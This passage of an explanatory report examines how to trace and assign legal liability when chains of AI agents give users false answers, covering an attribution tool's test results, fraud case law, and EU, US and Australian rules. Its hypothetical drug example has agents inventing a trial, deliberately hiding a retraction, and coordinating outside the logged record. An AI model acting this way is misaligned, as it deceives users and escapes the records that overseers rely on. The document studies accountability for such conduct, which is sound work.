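| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties only | 0.159 |

The language model did badly partly because it had to name one culprit, while nearly every failure involved both a solver and the agent that combined the solvers' answers. Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because of how it handled honest errors, in which a solver follows all its duties and reasons consistently but still reaches a wrong result. The version that knew the answers counted these errors as breaches, whereas the version that saw only the duties did not, in line with the researchers' own standard.

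That standard also helps to explain Audita's lead. The correct degrees in this test took duties into account, and only Audita used a list of duties. Without it, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time. The comparison shows that knowing the agents' duties matters a great deal for finding who broke them, but not that Audita is better at finding causes in these teams. The Shapley value was also more accurate than Audita with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

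Du and Chen found a clearer contrast in 300 simulated cases where an outside event caused the harm and no agent was at fault. Audita named no culprit in any of them, while language models given the logs named one every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. If an investigator asks a model which agent deceived the user, a confident answer is therefore not proof that any agent did.

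These advantages disappear when an investigator has only an old log. On the 184 failures in the Who&When benchmark, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while ordinary language-model judges did so in 41% to 51%. Du and Chen also have not tested the system on real robots or in a company's live software.

### Hidden influence, motives and truth

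A signed record misses what agents do outside it. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between simulated agents outside the log, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible. The software never shifted this blame to other agents in 1,200 incidents, but it could not identify everyone who had contributed. A record of the AI Village that covered the chat but not the shared folder would miss the empty file that led the agents to believe the contact list existed.

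An agent's motives are harder to record than its messages. A signed receipt can prove that the retraction notice reached the relay in variant 3, but not that the relay took it into account or meant to hide it. Even with a complete and authentic record, an investigator needs replays to test for either.

A correctly attributed claim can also be false. Suppose the producer accurately reports a published trial that turns out to be fraudulent. The producer has followed its duties, yet its message caused the false belief. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, unless agents that follow their duties never make mistakes. Such a test would have to both clear this producer and find it culpable. To resolve this, the auditor would have to decide whether the claim is true, which is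 what the user wanted the chain to find out. In this case, someone would have to examine the trial's original data or run another trial.

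## The people and companies behind the agents

A complete record may show which agent misled the user, but the user cannot recover money from an agent. Courts can order only people and organisations with legal personality to pay, and an agent has neither legal personality nor assets. Punishing an agent would achieve little, because its operator would pay any fine and could delete the agent and immediately start an identical copy.

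Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by seven academics, one of them also a judge, does not rule out holding agents themselves responsible. The law already treats companies as persons, and people expect companies to have the resources to repair the harm they cause. An agent that had adapted to its owner for years might become unique enough to be treated similarly, and its owner might have to insure it before letting it speak in public.

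The agents in the drug example fit this idea poorly, because the models behind them may serve thousands of other chains at once. Insurance would compensate victims, but the operator would pay the premium and could buy the same cover in its own name. An agent with legal personality and no money could even help the operator, which could tell victims to sue the agent.

### Who stands behind each link

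Four kinds of people or companies can contribute to a false answer.

| Party | What it decides | A possible fault in the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train the model | Releasing a model that readily invents trials |
| Builder of the chain | Which agents to connect, and what each one sees and passes on | Limiting the summariser to one sentence |
| Operator of an agent | Which tools, data and checks the agent has | Ignoring complaints that its relay overstates evidence |
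| User | What to ask, and what to do with the answer | Disregarding a warning that the evidence is weak |

One company may fill several of these roles. If different companies fill them, each may have done too little to deserve much blame, although together they caused the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. Variant 4, in which each agent removes one qualification, can easily be an example. The developer may have trained a model that writes briefly, the builder asked for brevity, and three operators accepted the default settings.

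Courts have long dealt with false statements that reach a victim through other people. To apply their rules to the drug example, suppose that three companies each operate one agent, and that a court attributes what each agent knew and wrote to its operator.

### Lies meant for someone further along

Under section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who makes a fraudulent misrepresentation to one person can be liable for money that another person loses by justifiably relying on it. The speaker must have intended or had reason to expect that the statement would reach that other person and influence their conduct in the type of transaction involved.

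The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1906. Misrepresentations Made to Persons Other Than the Plaintiff* (2025), a model jury instruction, quotes the section and summarises the official comments on it. The liar must have a special reason to expect that others will hear the statement, but need not have a particular person in mind. Expecting the statement to reach a certain class of people is enough.

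An operator that supplies its producer's reports to medical assistants has such a reason, because it knows that patients will read the answers. The section also applies if someone passes on only the "substance" of the statement. In variant 1, the producer's operator would therefore remain liable however the summariser worded the invented claim. In variant 2, the summariser changed the substance, so the user relied on something the producer never wrote.

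Earlier courts were less willing to let people further along the chain sue over a false statement. In the California Court of Appeal's *Geernaert v. Mitchell* (1995), a couple sued two former owners of their house over structural problems. An older decision quoted in the case had denied later buyers such a claim, reasoning that the original seller could have had no interest in whether they relied on the seller's statement. That may be true of someone who sells a single house, but an operator whose business is to supply claims for others to pass on does have such an interest.

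A liar can also defraud someone by deceiving their representative. California courts allow a claim if the representative relied on the lie, made the decision and carried it out. A relay that ordered the drug for the user without asking would be in that position. The user could then have a claim for the money lost without having believed anything false, if a court accepted that software can rely on a statement.

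### Writing a false statement and sending it

American securities law distinguishes more sharply between making a statement and passing it on. Federal Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits making untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued an investment adviser that had helped prepare a fund's allegedly misleading prospectuses.

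Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) summarises the decision. By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker takes the credit or blame. The dissenting judges objected that managers could then escape liability even if they committed fraud through an unwitting intermediary.

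In 2019, the Court considered an intermediary who knowingly passed on false statements. *Lorenzo v. SEC*, a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes how the investment banker Francis Lorenzo sent investors two emails in which his boss had written that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, although the company had publicly put its assets at less than $400,000. Under *Janus*, Lorenzo had not made the statement, because his boss had authority over it. But the Court held, six to two, that he had violated other parts of the rule, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

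The Court took for granted that Lorenzo intended to deceive. It stressed that he wrote directly to investors, invited their questions and did so as a vice president of his firm. It suggested that someone only marginally involved, such as a mailroom clerk, would typically not be liable. A relay resembles Lorenzo if it answers in its own name and offers to explain further, and the clerk if it can only forward a file.

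Sullivan & Cromwell note that someone who knowingly helps draft a falsehood for another person to deliver may escape liability. This gap matters for a dishonest producer, whose words reach the user only through others.

### Two innocent men and a bungalow

In variant 2, one agent knew how weak the evidence was and another told the user that the drug works. In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal considered whether one honest person's knowledge and another's false statement can together amount to fraud. A couple had bought a bungalow for £2,400 after an estate agent named Skinner told them any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and the building turned out to have subsided four times before. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement false, but had not authorised it and did not know Skinner was making it.

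The trial judge, Devlin, considered Skinner rash but not dishonest, and was not satisfied that Strain had committed fraud either. The buyers argued that a seller and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's words together amounted to fraud. Devlin replied that combining two innocent states of mind does not produce a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

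The result changes if either person is dishonest. Before he became a judge, Devlin had distinguished innocent cases where one person knows the truth and another speaks from fraudulent ones. If Strain had deliberately kept Skinner uninformed in the hope that he would mislead a buyer, Strain would have been liable. The same rule covers an executive who keeps a spokesperson ignorant, a case that is difficult for philosophical accounts of group lies. Someone who starts a lie is also liable if an innocent person repeats it to the victim.

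### Fraud claims in the four variants

The table applies these rules to the companies that operate the agents. It assumes the producer in variant 1 knew it had found no trial and the relay in variant 3 meant to mislead the user. For the securities cases, it also assumes the user was deciding whether to buy shares in the drug's manufacturer.

| Variant | Section 533 | *Janus* and *Lorenzo* | *Armstrong v. Strain* |
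|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The producer invents the trial | The producer's operator is liable | The relay's operator made the statement, but innocently, and the producer's operator may escape | The producer's operator is liable, because the others innocently carried its lie |
| 2. The summariser unwittingly drops the caveats | Nobody is liable | Nobody is liable | Nobody is liable, because the knowledge and the words came from different innocent parties |
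| 3. The relay hides the retraction | The relay's operator is liable for ordinary fraud, since it addressed the user directly | The relay's operator is liable as the maker or as a knowing disseminator | The relay's operator is liable, because it had both the knowledge and the words |
| 4. Each agent removes one qualification | Any operator whose agent meant to mislead may be liable | The relay's operator is liable if its agent meant to mislead, and the others may escape | Any operator whose agent meant to mislead may be liable, but innocent cuts do not add up |

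The relay's operator in variant 3 could object that a retraction does not prove the drug fails. This objection would not help if the relay had stopped believing the claim, because fraud also covers false statements made without believing them or without caring whether they are true.

The user in variant 2 has no fraud claim but may have one for negligence, which does not require dishonesty. The buyers' lawyer in *Armstrong v. Strain* wanted to keep this option open, but precedent then ruled it out. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords recognised such claims against someone who gives information or advice and takes on responsibility for it. The user could argue that the builder should have foreseen how a one-sentence limit would affect the caveats. It would be harder to show that the operator of an agent two handoffs away had taken on any responsibility towards the user.

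### When the knowledge is in a model

The results in the table depend on treating an agent's knowledge as its operator's. If a court considered only what employees knew, all three operators would be innocent in every variant, because no employee had read the messages. A company could then avoid liability for fraud by communicating through software. But if a court treated an operator as knowing everything its agent received, a company would count as dishonest whenever its relay missed a retraction notice among fifty pages of other material.

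At the trial in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin distinguished two senses of knowing a fact. A person may have it stored in the brain, more or less accessible when needed, or may be fully conscious of it. Deceit requires conscious knowledge. A model's parameters, the text it received or its written reasoning could contain the fact that a journal retracted the study. The parameters resemble Devlin's stored knowledge. Only the written reasoning looks much like conscious attention, and it may omit what actually influenced the answer.

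Devlin added that stored knowledge is the kind a person can show when asked directly. Wu and colleagues tested for something close to this by asking models a simpler question that depended on the same fact. On Devlin's view, a relay's correct answer to "Has the journal retracted this trial?" does not show that it deceived anyone. An investigator would still need evidence that the retraction influenced what the relay wrote, for example from replays without the notice.

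It is also unclear how many minds a chain contains. Strain and Skinner had one each, but the producer and the relay may run on the same model. If so, they share what the model learned in training but not what each has read since. Treating them as one mind would imply that the relay knew what was in the research report, which it never saw, so it makes more sense to distinguish agents by what they received.

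Lord Justice Singleton remarked in the Court of Appeal that when a company officer writes something untrue and many colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that the officer did not believe the statement or did not care whether it was true. This is relevant if one company runs all three agents. But the officer could have asked a colleague, and the inference is much weaker for a relay agent whose builder gave it only a summary and no way to ask questions. The fault is then more plausibly the builder's.

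### Stopping points for liability

Tomašev and colleagues worry that long chains of delegation create an accountability vacuum, since nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several steps away. They propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user
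- stop and ask the person who made the request for fresh authority

Because agents cannot pay, the operator would have to accept the liability. In the drug example, the relay's operator could guarantee the answer, including the work of the summariser and the producer. Otherwise the relay would have to ask the user before relying on those two agents.

The user would then have a single company to hold liable, and that company would have good reason to check its suppliers. It could presumably still recover money from them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain of contracts in which the user claims from the company they dealt with, which then claims from its own subcontractor.

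Something other than doubt has to trigger a firebreak, because no agent in variant 2 noticed a problem. A fixed trigger, such as any medical claim or every third handoff, would work but could interrupt the user often. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without thinking. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is included only to absorb the blame. A user who clicks "continue" gives authority without learning anything about the trial.

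Small operators also find it harder to give guarantees. In an invented example, one answer in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 claim, an average cost of 50 cents per answer. An operator that gives a million answers a month can expect about 100 claims a month and set its prices to cover them. An operator that gives 1,000 answers a month has the same average cost per answer, but pays it as a $5,000 claim about once every ten months. Insurance would spread the cost, but an insurer would need to know the reliability of the agents the operator depends on.

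The company doing the work can also make its promise credible by depositing money in advance. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues outline, the client can challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching amount, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides disputes that software cannot settle. An error found after that period affects only the company's reputation score. The scheme therefore works better for a programming task that the client can test immediately than for a claim about a drug, which may take years to disprove.

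### Making the deployer pay for everything

A simpler rule would hold the deployer, the company that offers the chain to users, fully liable for false answers. Users would not have to work out which agent went wrong, and the deployer could not avoid liability by keeping poor logs. The deployer is also often best placed to choose reliable agents, set their instructions and demand records from suppliers.

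The rule is less fair if the deployer has little control. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan points out that an orchestrator may select other companies' agents while running, so the deployer may not know which agents took part. In variant 1, the deployer would pay for a false answer invented by a producer it had never heard of. It could try to recover the money, but a small company that builds on a large vendor's model usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

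Some deployers would respond by refusing medical questions, and others by charging more for checked answers. Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety could then become a luxury good, leaving poorer users with unchecked agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as handling health data. Mandatory checks would also stop careless operators from undercutting careful ones.

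Srinivasan mentions a milder version, in which the developer of the orchestrating agent is presumed to bear primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That developer may be a different company from the deployer. The presumption would give the developer a reason to keep records, because it would need them to shift responsibility to someone else.

### Shares according to traced contribution

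Under a third approach, each company would pay according to how much its agent contributed. This is arguably the fairest approach, and it gives every operator a reason to improve its own agent. But different methods of computing the shares give different results, and some give odd ones. The Shapley value, for example, can assign larger shares to agents that copied a lie than to those that invented it. A court would have to combine any computed share with a finding about who broke a duty.

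Dividing liability can also leave the user without full compensation. Suppose the user loses $6,000 and, based on the log, the summariser's operator should bear 80% and the other two operators 10% each. If the summariser's operator is bankrupt, the user receives only $1,200. Under joint and several liability, the user could claim the full $6,000 from either of the others.

This approach also rewards companies for keeping no logs. If the log in this example did not exist and the court divided the loss equally, the summariser's operator would pay $2,000 instead of $4,800. To remove this advantage, a court could presume that a missing record would have counted against whoever should have kept it. This presumption would be harsh on a small operator that lost its data by accident, and it works only if the operator knew beforehand what to record.

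The approaches can be combined. The deployer could compensate the user in full and then recover money from the other companies according to their contributions. The user would not need any logs, while the deployer would have a strong reason to require them from its suppliers. This seems better than any one approach alone, although the deployer would still bear the loss if a supplier was bankrupt or had excluded liability in its contract.

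### Logging and liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record relevant events automatically, and their providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. An assistant is not high-risk merely because it answers a question about a drug, and the act does not specifically require a record of every message between agents.

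These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Other parts of the act already apply, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

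The AI Act does not settle who compensates a victim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves the revised Product Liability Directive as the main EU law on the subject. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

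If several companies are liable for the same harm, their liability is joint and several, meaning the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them. A company that integrates a small supplier's software can agree by contract not to recover money from that supplier, which gives the supplier some protection.

The directive also makes it riskier to withhold logs. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept logs has none to disclose. Even then, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

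The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of a useless drug. It is also uncertain whether a false answer makes software defective. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it contained harmful health advice. The revised directive likewise does not treat information as a product. A user who fell ill after following the relay's answer would have to argue that the defect lay in how the chain worked, not only in what the answer said.

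### The United States and Australia

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' agents interact. The law's wording appears to exclude the defence for all three, but it does not determine how they should share the cost.

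She argues that established doctrines have similar gaps:

- Product liability has rules for component parts, but these assume that someone chose the parts in advance. An orchestrator may choose other agents while it is running.
- Employers answer for what their employees do at work. Applying this rule to agents requires a principal who authorised the act, and nobody may have authorised a delegation between two companies' agents.
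- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but without records of the handoffs they have little basis for dividing fault.

Srinivasan therefore proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linked to its developer. The technical basis for this partly exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions, and the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In her view, a legal duty to use such tools is missing.

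The proposed entry would identify the producer in variant 1 and the summariser in variant 2. It could miss the relay's knowledge in variant 3, because a retraction notice found through a search is neither an instruction nor an output. A logging duty would also have to cover what an agent receives from its tools.

Australia's August 2026 study by Reid and colleagues distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the interacting agents have. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on shared rules. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure without a central authority. A single organisation has fewer controls available in each successive setting. The study imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations.

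The same is true of its ability to obtain logs. A company that runs the whole drug chain can record every handoff. If three companies run it under shared rules, those rules can require each to keep records and disclose them after an incident. If the relay finds the producer on the open internet, the relay's operator can record what the relay received but cannot make a stranger reveal whether the trial was invented.
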